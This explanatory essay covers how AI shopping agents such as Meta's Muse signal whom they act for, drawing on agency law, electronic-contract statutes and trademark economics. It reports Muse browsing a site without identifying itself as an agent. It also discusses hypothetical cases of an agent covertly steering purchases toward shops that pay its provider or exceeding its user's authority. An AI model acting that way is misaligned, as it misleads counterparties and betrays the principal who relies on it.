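# How AI agents can signal whom they act for in commerce

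## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for someone in commerce?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes steps such as searching, negotiating or paying on someone's behalf. Commerce through such software is called agentic commerce. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes it as online shopping in which the agent completes the transaction instead of only suggesting what to buy. The word "agent" has no legal force here and doesn't settle who is responsible for what the software does. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal. The other party to the deal, human or software, is the counterparty.

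Counterparties have practical reasons to care whom they are dealing with, including fraud, returns and disputed payments. A group of large banks has published the principle that everyone involved should know when an AI agent is helping to make a transaction, and on whose behalf (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?*). Practice in late 2026 falls far short of this principle. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a worldwide system of identification codes for companies, argues that existing law can already allocate responsibility and liability, but that there are too few practical ways to show that a principal actually delegated something to an agent.

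### The parties to one purchase

Suppose Dana, a shopper in Ohio, asks her agent for a navy wool coat in medium for $200 or less. Her agent is Muse, which Meta released in the United States in September 2026. Dana is the principal. Meta is the agent provider, the company that runs the agent. It also makes the underlying model, Muse Spark, according to its *Introducing Muse*. But often one company makes the model and another runs the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the developers who build a system from the deployer who operates it and serves it to users, with the example of Microsoft, which put OpenAI's models into its own products.

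Muse works from a virtual computer in the cloud, with its own browser. It looks first on a marketplace, which is a platform, meaning an online service where others trade and which may run its own agents. (Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace in September, as PYMNTS reported in *Amazon Bars Meta's Muse AI Agent From eCommerce Marketplace* (2026).) The agent then finds the coat for $180 at a small web shop, the seller. It puts the coat in the cart and stops, because Muse checks with its user before a purchase. Dana taps "yes" on her phone. Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe, generates a single-use card number that hides her real card, and the agent uses it at the checkout. A payment network such as Visa or Mastercard sends the charge to the card's bank, the bank approves it, and the shop packs the coat.

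Stripe is arguably a seventh party here, and a strong one. Yang reports in *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that the card networks are uneasy about Stripe's lead in payments by agents such as Muse.

In an ordinary online order, according to the US law firm FBT Gibbons, a merchant sees a logged-in account, a device it recognises, a payment credential, and a user clicking through a familiar page. These signals don't strictly prove who is buying, but they point to one person closely enough for trade to go on as if they did. With Dana's coat, they no longer all point to the same person.

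| What the shop can check | Dana orders the coat herself | Her agent orders it through the shop's web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Her login, perhaps with past orders | A guest checkout, or her login if she lent it to the agent |
| Device | A phone or laptop that may have visited before | A browser on a computer in the cloud |
| Behaviour on the page | A person scrolling and typing | Software opening pages and filling in forms |
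| Card | Her own card, perhaps one she has used there before | A number that works once |
| Name and address | Hers | Hers, as the agent entered them |
| The decision to buy | Her click on the button | The agent's click; she gave her approval in Meta's app |

The name and address only establish where the parcel goes. The name on a gift order differs from the cardholder's, and so may the name on an order placed with a stolen card. The last row causes more trouble because, although Dana did approve the purchase and Muse keeps a record of everything it has done, both the approval and the record are with Meta rather than the shop. If a black coat arrives and Dana tells her bank she never ordered a black one, the shop can show only that a browser filled in a form.

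The order could also have come through a commerce protocol, a shared format in which the shop hands its checkout directly to the agent. The shop then knows from the start that it is dealing with software. Payment is a separate problem. The designers of AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, note that today's payment systems assume a human starts each purchase and have no secure way to check an agent's authenticity or authority. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, likewise calls for a reliable way to verify "who or what is acting".

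### Five facts that people run together

"Who placed this order?" sounds like one question. For an agent's order it covers at least five facts:

1. whether the caller is automated;
2. which provider runs it;
3. who the principal is;
4. what the principal has permitted the agent to do, which is the agent's authority;
5. who else has a stake in the agent's choices, through an affiliation: a tie of ownership, payment or sponsorship between the agent and a platform, seller or advertiser.

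Others divide the question differently. FBT Gibbons separates identity, authority and intent, where intent means that the human wanted this particular result. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, the payments consultant David Birch (2026) tells merchants to ask which agent this is, for whom it acts, and whether that person told it to do this. Both lists take the merchant's point of view, which is probably why they omit affiliation, since the person it can hurt most is the agent's own principal.

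In practice, a shop may know one of the five facts without knowing the others. For example, it may know only that a visitor is software, because its bot filter flagged forms being filled in faster than anyone types. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a fraud-prevention company's report on the Black Friday season, warns that agents which use a shop's ordinary pages look just like the automation that bot rules are meant to stop, and that fraud rings use the same tools. The shop therefore can't tell whether the visitor is Dana's agent or a criminal's script, and blocking all flagged visits turns away both.

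A shop can also know who the principal is without knowing that an agent is acting for them. In its launch announcement, Meta promised support for the password manager 1Password, so that Muse could use a person's existing logins. A shop that receives Dana's login correctly recognises her as an existing customer, but may never learn that software is using her account. Agents do not always disclose this. Loosemore runs a website that gives British households their bin collection dates, and in September 2026 he had a friend in the United States send Muse to it. The site offers an interface for programs and another specifically for AI agents. Muse used neither, and instead navigated the web page as a person would, without identifying itself as an agent. This was a single visit to a site that sells nothing, so it proves little about Muse in general, but it does show that an agent may not identify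 itself even when a site gives it a convenient way to do so.

Knowing which company provides an agent does little to identify the agent's principal. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on October 21, 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. If a shop knows only that it is dealing with Muse, the principal could be any of those people. Birch sees the same problem in the card networks' schemes. He welcomes Mastercard's position that only registered agents can transact, but argues that registration shows that the network knows the agent. It is not portable, legally recognised proof of who the principal is or what that principal has authorised. The problem is worse when the principal is a company, as it is for software that reorders stock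 or pays invoices. Birch writes that the agent's credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody" if the chain of authority starts with a shell company.

Even if the shop knows for certain that the order is Dana's, the agent may not have had authority to place it. Suppose she asked for navy, but navy is sold out and the agent buys black, or it adds a $15 scarf that still keeps the total under $200. Either choice might exceed its authority. FBT Gibbons discusses digital tokens that record what an agent may do, such as spend up to $50. Such a token shows the spending limit, but it is much weaker evidence that the principal understood the conditions attached to the permission or would have accepted a substitute. The firm notes that no court has yet decided whether this kind of technical permission can stand in for legal authority. It also points out that strong authentication proves that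 a known device or program acted, but not that the human looked at the purchase.

The company behind an agent may also have a stake in the sale. Zuckerberg said on the same call that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Imagine two shops with the same coat at the same price, one of which pays the fee. Muse could identify itself as software, name Meta and Dana, and prove her $200 limit without revealing why it chose one shop over the other. The fee was still a plan in October and is not evidence that Muse steers anyone, but it would give Meta a clear incentive to favour shops that pay. Osmonbekov points out that such an agent also gives Meta more influence over which sellers people find. Two years earlier, Chan and colleagues had written that agents could subtly benefit their developers, in the way that large platforms favour their own products.

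### When the agent is on the other side

Meta's announcement also offers Muse as a way of "selling a car for more". In that case the buyer, rather than the shop, may not know whom the agent acts for. Someone who answers an advertisement for a used car may be bargaining over messages with software. The buyer would like to know whether a human is typing, whether the principal is a private owner or a dealer, and whether the agent can commit to the price it has named. If the buyer doesn't suspect that there is an owner behind the messages, that owner is an undisclosed principal in agency law.

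In advertising, the question of whom an agent acts for arises in two ways. An agent that places advertisements buys space for an advertiser, and the website selling the space may want to know who is paying. An agent that delivers advertising talks to the shopper directly. For example, a shopping assistant might recommend a particular coat partly because the coat's maker paid. The shopper thinks the assistant is working for them, but in making that recommendation it is working for the coat's maker. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that software that browses for people is less susceptible to advertisements designed for human eyes. Sellers therefore have a growing reason to try paying whoever runs a shopper's agent.

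Both sides of a deal may also be software. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, for secure dealings between a consumer's agent and a business's agent. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects agents to eventually stop clicking through websites like humans, though she concedes that adoption will be uneven. When two agents deal with each other, each has to establish the same things about the other. Birch thinks merchants overlook that they will be checked too. Dana's agent will have to decide whether the shop is a real business, whether it is the one it claims to be, and whether the bank account is the right one. Birch expects software to be far less likely than people to accept a lookalike web address or a missing tax number.

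### How common agent purchases are

Purchases by AI agents are rare but growing very fast from almost nothing. Ndidi Oteh, who heads the marketing group Accenture Song, said agents made less than 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, and that their share could reach 10% the following year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents over that long weekend, or about one dollar for every 2,000 in total payments it processed over the same period a year earlier, which came to $40 billion (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, citing the *New York Times*). Stripe's head of economic research described it as "a three-month-old technology."

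In the merchant network that Forter monitors, agents placed 197 times as many orders in the last days of November as in the 2025 peak season, and their average order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Agents may still place few orders overall, since the increase could have started from a tiny number. Forter also sells fraud protection, and its data cover its own clients. However, Zuckerberg reported a similar order size for Muse, saying that shopping was its most common use and that the average purchase was over $200.

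Surveys produce much larger numbers because they measure broader uses of AI in shopping. In a National Retail Federation survey that Bisaha (2026) cites in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their shopping over Black Friday weekend, which includes asking a chatbot for gift ideas. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. Mastercard's *Encoding trust & control in the agentic world* puts the share willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously at one in ten.

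The card networks' announcements in Europe are mostly about readiness. Visa announced live agent transactions in July 2026 with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, including lastminute.com and Frasers. Mastercard says all its European issuers can now support its Agent Pay service, and it and Danske Bank have completed Denmark's first payment made entirely by an AI agent. As Birch reports them, neither announcement includes the number of purchases.

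For a shop trying to tell whom it is dealing with, how agents place orders matters more than how many they place. In Forter's network, the share of agent orders placed through shops' ordinary pages rather than a protocol rose from 15% in the week of September 7 to 80% in the week of November 23. By then Muse, which uses the ordinary pages and was released on September 8, accounted for 53% of agent orders. PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail's Next Agentic Commerce Advantage* (2026), published on September 2, before Muse's release, found that only 23% of merchants could clearly identify both the traffic and the purchases that AI drove.

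## Who is bound by a deal when the agent does not say whom it acts for?

Courts in common-law countries have long had rules for buyers who turn out to be buying for someone else. In the United States, the standard summary of these rules is the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Under its definition, agency arises when two persons agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Because both must be persons, the rules are easiest to follow with a human as the agent.

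Suppose Dana has no Muse and asks her friend Sam to buy the navy coat. The shop agrees to send it with an invoice for $180, due in 14 days. The coat arrives, but nobody pays. Whom can the shop sue?

### Disclosed, unidentified and undisclosed principals

That depends on what the shop knew when it made the contract. Dana is a disclosed principal if the shop knew that Sam was buying for her. She is an unidentified principal if it knew he was buying for someone but not for whom, and an undisclosed principal if it took Sam himself for the buyer. Assuming that Dana did authorise the purchase, sections 6.01 to 6.03 of the Restatement produce these results:

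| What Sam wrote to the shop | Dana's status | Who owes the $180 |
|---|---|---|
| "The coat is for Dana, here are her details" | Disclosed (6.01) | Dana alone |
| "I'm buying this for a friend" | Unidentified (6.02) | Dana and Sam |
| "I'd like the navy coat in medium" | Undisclosed (6.03) | Sam, and also Dana |

The parties can agree otherwise. Sam could promise to pay even though he has named Dana, and the shop's terms could exclude any buyer other than the person ordering. The shop can collect its $180 only once.

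Sam gets out of the debt by naming Dana. The rules reward this disclosure because a seller has to judge whether the buyer can pay and will perform, as Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law*. Once the shop knows about Dana, it can check her credit, ask her for a deposit or turn her down. If it knows only about Sam, he is the only person it can check, so it may hold him to the deal. Telling the shop that he is buying "for a friend" doesn't release him, because the shop still can't check the friend.

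Why Dana should owe anything in the last row is less obvious, since the shop never relied on her. Rasmusen, an economist, defends the rule as efficient, using a principle from accident law that puts a loss on whoever could have avoided it most easily. Dana chose Sam and told him what to buy, so she was better placed than the shop to prevent trouble. She also has the coat. The rule also protects Dana, because if the shop had taken the money and sent nothing, she could have enforced the contract herself.

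### When the agent oversteps or lies

So far Sam has had actual authority, meaning that he reasonably believed, from what Dana told or showed him, that she wanted him to make this purchase. Now suppose she set a limit of $200 and he orders a coat for $320. Dana may still owe the money, through apparent authority. This exists when the shop reasonably believes that Sam may act for her and that belief comes from something Dana herself did, not from Sam's own assurances. If she wrote to the shop last month that Sam handles her orders, she probably owes the $320 and has to take up the limit with him.

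DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes two cases that show what a principal must have done to be bound by a deal. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a railway company sold old railcars for scrap to a man who wrote from an email address at recoveryexpress.com. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The railway sued Recovery Express, which had given him the address although he held no position there, and lost. The court reasoned that if an email address were enough to bind the company, any employee who had one, "down to the night watchman", could commit it to the same contracts as its president. In the other case, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company had told its agent to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to the takings of each recital. The agent instead promised them unconditional pay, which was the custom in the music business. The court held the company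 to the promise because no singer had reason to suspect that the agent's authority was limited.

A web request that provably comes from Muse is like the email address in the railcar case. It shows a connection to Meta but not what Dana allowed. Her private $200 limit is like Edison's private instruction.

A shop that has never heard of Dana can't rely on apparent authority, because it has no belief about her. Section 2.06 of the Restatement fills part of this gap. An undisclosed principal may not rely on private instructions that leave the agent with less authority than an outsider would reasonably have assumed if they had known about the principal. Staying undisclosed therefore doesn't make it easier for Dana to enforce her limit against the shop.

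If none of these rules binds Dana, the shop can make a claim against Sam under section 6.10, the implied warranty of authority. Anyone who claims to make a contract for someone else implicitly promises that they have the power to do so. If Sam lacked that power, he owes the shop compensation for its loss, including the profit it expected. He avoids liability only if Dana later approves the purchase, if he told the shop that he was making no such promise, or if the shop knew he had no authority. Riedl and Desai point out that this rule spares the shop from having to verify authority before each sale.

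Section 6.11 covers agents who falsely deny having a principal. Say a shop has stopped selling to Dana because she wears coats for a weekend and returns them. Sam knows this, but when he buys a coat for her and the shop asks, he says it is for himself. Because Sam had notice that the shop would not have dealt with Dana, the shop may cancel the contract and reclaim the coat instead of suing for the price. The section requires a false statement, so the shop can't cancel on this ground if Sam simply never mentions Dana, which gives a shop that cares who the real buyer is a reason to ask.

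### Acting openly in German law

In Germany, if Sam had kept quiet about Dana, only he would owe the shop, whereas in America both would. Under section 164 of the Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, an agent's declaration binds the principal directly if the agent acts within his authority and "in the name of a principal". Sam doesn't have to say that he is acting for someone else if the circumstances make it clear. But if his intention to do so isn't evident, he is the buyer, even if he never meant to buy for himself.

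Schuster's *The principles of German civil law*, an older treatise for English readers, describes a commission merchant who buys goods on a client's orders but deals with the seller in his own name. English lawyers would call this merchant an agent, but German lawyers would not. German courts relax the disclosure requirement for everyday purchases that the buyer pays for on the spot, where the seller has no reason to care who the buyer is, but not for purchases where the invoice is still unpaid.

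The Code also has a version of the warranty of authority. If Sam orders in Dana's name without her permission, the contract depends on her approval. The shop can ask Dana whether she approves, and if she doesn't answer within two weeks, that counts as a refusal. If she refuses, the shop can either hold Sam to the purchase or claim damages from him. If Sam didn't know that he lacked authority, he owes only what the shop lost by relying on him, and he owes nothing if the shop should have known that he lacked it. Under American law, such an agent is also liable for the shop's expected profit.

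### Software in Sam's place

Now give the errand back to Muse, and suppose that it orders the coat by message on the same terms. A court that applied the Restatement by analogy would leave the unpaid shop in this position:

| Rule | What the shop can do about the $180 |
|---|---|
| Disclosed principal | Sue Dana. Nothing has changed, since Sam would have owed nothing. |
| Unidentified principal | Sue Dana, once it finds out who she is. Meta knows, but the shop may need a court order to get her name. |
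| Undisclosed principal | Sue Dana, if it ever discovers that she exists. Until then it has nobody to sue. |
| Apparent authority | Sue Dana even for an order over her limit, if she had told the shop that Muse may order for her. |
| Warranty of authority | Get nothing from Muse. Whether Meta gives the warranty in its place is an open question. |
| False denial of a principal | Cancel and reclaim the coat, if Dana knew that the shop would refuse her and had Muse deny acting for anyone. |
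| German Civil Code, section 164 | Argue that the order was Dana's own declaration, because software can't be the buyer in Sam's place. |

The shop cannot collect the debt from a software agent as it could from Sam, because software owns nothing and nobody can sue it. The threat of liability that gave Sam a reason to name Dana also has no effect on a program. Riedl and Desai call this the "disclosure problem". In their account, computer scientists have mostly modelled an agent's relationship with its user or programmer and left out third parties, who need to know about a principal to decide whether to make a deal. They propose that developers train agents to disclose their principals as part of training them to be honest.

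Many of Muse's orders fit none of the three categories, because Muse fills in Dana's name at the checkout. The common-law rules were made for a seller who can see the agent but may not know of the principal, whereas this shop sees Dana's name and doesn't know that an agent placed the order. Since the shop knows the debtor's name from the start, the dispute will be about whether Dana authorised an order she didn't place herself.

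Some lawyers think the whole analogy is a mistake. DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, argues that a program can be neither agent nor principal, because it isn't a person that can hold rights and owe duties. She sees it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, and thinks the user bears the consequences of any malfunction, even one that neither the designer nor the user foresaw. On this view Dana bought the coat herself, using Muse, and the shop doesn't need rules about undisclosed principals to hold her to the deal. The shop would always have a debtor, though it might still have to find her. But DeMott was writing in the mid-2000s about programs that traded within limits set in advance, and the comparison with a fax machine is weaker for a program that chooses the shop, the coat and perhaps the colour.

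The legal scholar Noam Kolt takes the analogy more seriously in *Governing AI Agents*. He uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify where AI agents will cause problems, for example because users can't see what their agents know or do. But he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software that acts very fast and for reasons people can't inspect. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also oppose applying agency law directly. They treat it as a specification of harms to avoid, and look to software engineering for ways to prevent them.

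This seems the most useful reading of the analogy, but it doesn't ensure that the shop gets paid. Engineers can learn from a specification that an agent should name Dana, but if the agent doesn't, a court still has to decide who owes the shop.

### What US law settles about contracts made by software

Dana can't escape the debt by arguing that no human at the shop read the order, or that she never read the checkout page. Ohio, like every state except New York, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Section 14, quoted here from Minnesota's version in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (2025), allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. The term covers any program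 that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* concludes that today's AI agents arguably qualify.

Section 14 does not settle whose electronic agent placed the order. The operations of such programs "will bind the user of the machine", according to the official commentary that Proskauer quotes, which agrees with DeMott's view, but the shop must still show that Dana was the user. The federal E-SIGN Act explicitly sets the same condition, since a contract made through an electronic agent is valid under it as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". New York's statute doesn't mention electronic agents, and Proskauer expects that courts there might turn to E-SIGN.

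The law on mistakes is less settled. If Muse orders a black coat instead of a navy one, Dana might invoke section 10 of UETA, which covers errors in electronic records. Proskauer thinks that section could matter when an agent misreads an instruction, and that the outcome may depend on whether the system had a step for catching errors. Muse has such a step, since it asks its user for approval before buying. If that request showed a black coat and Dana tapped "yes", she has a weak case.

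Section 14 also leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. The shop's terms might include a late-payment fee, on a page that only Muse opened. The lawyer Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, expects courts to apply familiar doctrine, asking how the shop presented its terms and which act counted as accepting them. That act could be Dana's original instruction, her tap in Meta's app or the agent's click. Courts have usually rejected complaints about standard online terms because the customer could have read them. Patel argues that this reasoning is weaker when the customer never visited the page, although he still expects judges to be reluctant to strike out standard terms altogether. Dana would probably owe the $180 in any event, but she could contest the late fee.

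### User, provider or deployer

It makes sense for Dana to pay for a coat that she asked for and received. The case for making users liable is harder to make when the agent does something they didn't want. According to the UETA commentary, the intention behind an automated contract comes from "the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer objects that the programmer and the user can be different people with different aims. Meta programs Muse, for example, and Dana uses it. If a provider designed its agent to prefer a partner's shop, the purchase would partly reflect the provider's intention. (A human agent who favored a partner's shop in this way would breach the duty of loyalty.) Proskauer doubts that a small mismatch in aims would shift liability from the user, but thinks that a larger one could raise harder questions.

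The agent provider is the closest substitute for Sam. Meta can pay, the shop may be able to see that Muse placed the order, and Meta knows who Dana is. Riedl and Desai suggest that a future court might hold developers liable for harm if they hide whom an agent works for, or fail to train it to disclose this. This is a prediction, not existing law. Meta could object that it never wanted the coat and would become the guarantor of all its users' purchases. A court could respond by giving Meta the same choice Sam had, to name the principal or pay. This would be a modest burden because Meta already has the name, and it would restore the incentive to disclose that disappears when software replaces a human.

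Providers already try to shift the risk to users. Proskauer found that the terms of service for early AI devices generally disclaim responsibility for what the products do, and some also require users to cover claims arising from their use. Such terms can determine whether Meta or Dana ultimately bears a loss, but they don't bind the shop, which never agreed to them.

A business that deploys an agent under its own name has the weakest grounds for denying responsibility for it. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and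 applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused. Its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded requests made after travel.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

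Rivers decided *Moffatt* on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, although lawyers often cite it as showing that a chatbot can bind a company to a contract. The airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its statements were accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. Everyone knew whose chatbot it was, so the case does not settle what happens when an agent conceals its principal. It is still relevant to the unpaid coat. If the shop's own chatbot had told Dana that she could pay in 60 days, the shop would struggle to disown the statement and charge her for paying late. If the chatbot had told Muse instead, a court would first have to decide whether Dana can rely on a statement that only her software read.

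### How far a payment guarantee helps

Most online shops avoid these questions by taking a card. Once the bank approves the charge, the shop has little need to know who is legally the buyer. Riedl and Desai expect such guarantees, together with the information that passes through interfaces built for programs, to meet much of a seller's need for disclosure. Relying on such interfaces looks optimistic for now, since most agent orders in Forter's network go through shops' ordinary web pages, although the card is available there too.

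Its protection can fail when the principal disputes the order. A bank can often reverse a payment if the principal believes that the agent exceeded its authority, which Riedl and Desai count as a safeguard. But the reversal leaves the shop without the coat or the $180. The shop must then work out again who owes it the money, and has to prove that Dana authorised the order.

Deals that involve no upfront payment lack even this protection. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table, no card to charge and no customer's name. Its only recourse is against the bot's developer, if the restaurant can identify the developer.

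## What do trademarks show about signalling source and affiliation?

The restaurant with the empty table would have been better off if it had recognised the bot's developer when the booking came in and remembered how that developer's earlier bookings had turned out. Buyers of ordinary goods get this kind of help from trademarks. A trademark is a word, symbol or other sign that distinguishes one firm's goods or services from those of other firms. *Trademark Law* (Landes and Posner, 1987) gave the standard economic account of why the law protects such signs, starting from the effort buyers put into finding out what they are being offered.

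### What a mark saves the buyer

Their main example is decaffeinated coffee. General Foods sold one under the name Sanka. Without that name, a customer would have had to ask for the decaffeinated coffee made by General Foods, and even then the waiter might have brought the wrong one, because the company made several. In the model, the buyer therefore pays partly in money and partly in effort:

π = P + H(T)

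Here π is the full price, P is the price in money, and H is the search cost, meaning the time, money and effort a buyer spends finding out what a product is like. T is the strength of the trademark, or how much a buyer can learn from seeing it. H falls as T rises, so a product with a familiar name can have a higher money price than an unfamiliar one and still have a lower full price.

*Biasing Brands* (Sheff, 2011) illustrates the idea with numbers before criticising it. A customer would pay up to $3 for a soft drink with a certain flavour, and a manufacturer can sell one for $2. If it costs her $2 to find out which drink has that flavour, the full price is $4 and she buys nothing. If the manufacturer instead spends 50 cents a bottle on advertising and labelling, she recognises the name and pays $2.50, and both sides gain.

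A firm can also charge more when its trademark saves buyers search costs. In a later version of the model, in *Posner on Beanie Babies*, Landes (2007) gives the price that buyers will pay as P = P₀ + αI + βM. P₀ is the price of a product with no useful name or image, I is the information that the firm provides to cut search costs, M is the firm's image, and α and β convert I and M into dollars. A study of Bordeaux wines by Buccafusco, Masur and Whalen is consistent with this model. According to Spencer West's *A Rose By Any Other Name*, a law firm's account of the study, distinctive names go with higher prices, and Buccafusco sees the advantage for $10 bottles as well as $1,000 ones. But we can't tell from higher prices alone whether drinkers are paying for easier searching or for prestige.

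A buyer can benefit from a trademark without knowing which company is behind it, according to a footnote in *El contenido económico del Derecho de Marcas*, a Spanish translation of work by Landes and Posner. Someone who liked Sanka last week can order it again without ever having heard of General Foods. Similarly, an agent's name could help a shop predict trouble even if the shop doesn't know which company to sue.

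### When a mark can be trusted

All of this depends on exclusive use of the name. If a second company could sell its coffee as Sanka, customers would have to go back to reading the small print. The name also needs a stable meaning, because buyers rely on last month's coffee to predict this month's. Landes and Posner argue that a firm with a valuable mark is reluctant to let quality slip, since it would lose much of what it invested in the name.

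Self-interest doesn't stop outsiders from copying a mark, however, because copying costs little and is more profitable the stronger the mark is. Landes and Posner therefore think that marks lower search costs only if the law penalises false use. Without a penalty, free riders would eventually destroy the information in the name, and firms that foresaw this might never build up a strong mark.

In the full model, search cost also depends on W, the supply of other words and symbols available as marks. The supply of invented names such as Kodak and Exxon is practically infinite, so reserving one takes almost nothing away from rivals. Exclusive rights would be harmful if good names were scarce. However, the abundance of names makes it harder to judge agents by name, because a provider with a bad record can drop its name and pick a new one. A shop would be sensible to place little trust in an unfamiliar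 name.

### An agent's name at the checkout

Trademarks were designed to identify goods and firms, so applying the theory to agents takes several steps of inference. The shop has to search instead of the buyer, and it wants to know whether an order will go bad, for example through fraud or a disputed payment. The weakest step is assuming that an agent's name helps predict this. Meta doesn't control whether Dana pays her bills in the way that General Foods controlled what went into Sanka. It can make bad orders rarer by screening its users, asking them to confirm purchases and suspending those who cheat. Even so, more than 10 million principals share the agent's name, so it can show only how their orders turn out on average.

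The following numbers are invented to illustrate the choice. A shop loses $200 on each bad order, roughly the $180 coat plus postage and bank fees. Five percent of the orders that agents place are bad. A full check costs $4 and catches every bad order without turning away any good ones. Some agents carry a mark, which costs the shop $0.05 to read.

| What the shop does | Average cost per order |
|---|---|
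| Accepts every order | 5% × $200 = $10.00 |
| Checks every order | $4.00 |
| Accepts marked orders, of which 0.5% are bad | $0.05 + $1.00 = $1.05 |
| Accepts marked orders, of which 1% are bad | $0.05 + $2.00 = $2.05 |
| Accepts marked orders, of which 2% are bad | $0.05 + $4.00 = $4.05 |
| Accepts marked orders, of which 5% are bad | $0.05 + $10.00 = $10.05 |

Relying on the mark costs less than a full check as long as fewer than about 2% of the orders carrying it are bad. The break-even rate is the cost of a check minus the cost of reading the mark, divided by the loss on a bad order, or ($4 − $0.05) ÷ $200 = 1.975%.

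A mark can save a shop money even if many agents lack one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agent orders are bad, and 600 orders carry the mark, of which only 3 are bad. The shop spends $50 looking for the mark on all 1,000 orders, loses $600 on the 3 bad orders it accepts, and spends $1,600 checking the 400 unmarked ones. The total is $2.25 an order, compared with $4 for checking every order. The shop still has to check the unmarked orders, because almost 12% of them are bad.

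A shop can tolerate few forgeries of a mark. If 0.5% of genuinely marked orders and all forged ones are bad, the shop should stop relying on the mark once forgeries make up about 1.5% of the orders carrying it. Anyone can type the word "Muse" into a web request, so forgeries of a plain-text name would probably exceed that share as soon as criminals found the name useful.

### False ties under the Lanham Act

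A shop might also skip the $4 check because it believes a company it trusts stands behind the agent. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, covers false impressions of this kind. A business is liable if it uses a name, symbol or misleading statement in commerce that is likely to confuse people about its "affiliation, connection, or association" with someone else. The section also covers confusion about whether its goods, services or commercial activities come from someone else, or have someone else's sponsorship or approval.

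Landes illustrates this with Crest toothpaste. If another firm sold a mouthwash called Crest, many shoppers would think the toothpaste's maker, Procter & Gamble, had made or licensed it. By the same reasoning, a developer with no tie to Amazon would be in legal trouble if it named its product "Amazon Buying Agent", even if the agent placed every order correctly.

In less obvious cases, courts try to see the market as an ordinary consumer would. *Navigating the Algorithmic Marketplace* (Pane, 2024) lists what they consider, including how alike the marks look and sound, how closely the products are related, how much care buyers take, and whether anyone was actually confused. Consumer surveys are common evidence.

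Two cases against Amazon show that clear labelling can decide a trademark dispute. In *Multi Time Machine v. Amazon* (2015), a watchmaker complained that when shoppers searched Amazon for its watches, which Amazon didn't sell, Amazon showed them competitors' watches. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Amazon because each result clearly named its maker. In *Williams-Sonoma v. Amazon* (2019), a web search for the retailer brought up an advertisement inviting people to buy "Williams & Sonoma" on Amazon. The court in that case found that the advertisement could plausibly support a claim because its wording might mislead people about Amazon's tie to the retailer. An agent that shops on many sites would therefore do well to name its provider and state that it has no tie to those sites. The same issue arises for Amazon's own Buy for Me, which places orders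 on other companies' websites.

Section 43(a) gives the shop little direct help. Pane cites the Supreme Court's statement in *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014) that the right to sue belongs to competitors, not consumers. A shop that accepts a bad order from a fake Muse is probably in the consumer's position. Meta could sue the impostor to protect its name, and a Federal Trade Commission rule separately prohibits impersonating a business.

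The false-association part of section 43(a) is also a poor tool against ties that an agent hides. If Muse recommends a shop without mentioning that the shop pays Meta a fee, nobody has borrowed another company's name or claimed a connection that doesn't exist. If Meta advertised Muse as impartial, a competitor might sue under the section's false-advertising part, but Dana could not.

### Naming someone else's brand

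Agents often have to name other companies to explain what they do. An agent that can order from Amazon needs to tell people so, and trademark law generally allows this. Landes discusses *Ty v. Perryman* (2002), in which the maker of Beanie Babies, stuffed toys, sued a woman who sold second-hand ones at bargainbeanies.com. The trial court barred her from using "Beanie" in her business name or web address. Posner, by then an appeals judge, reversed the decision. He compared the ban to forbidding a used-car dealer who specialises in Chevrolets from mentioning Chevrolet in his advertising.

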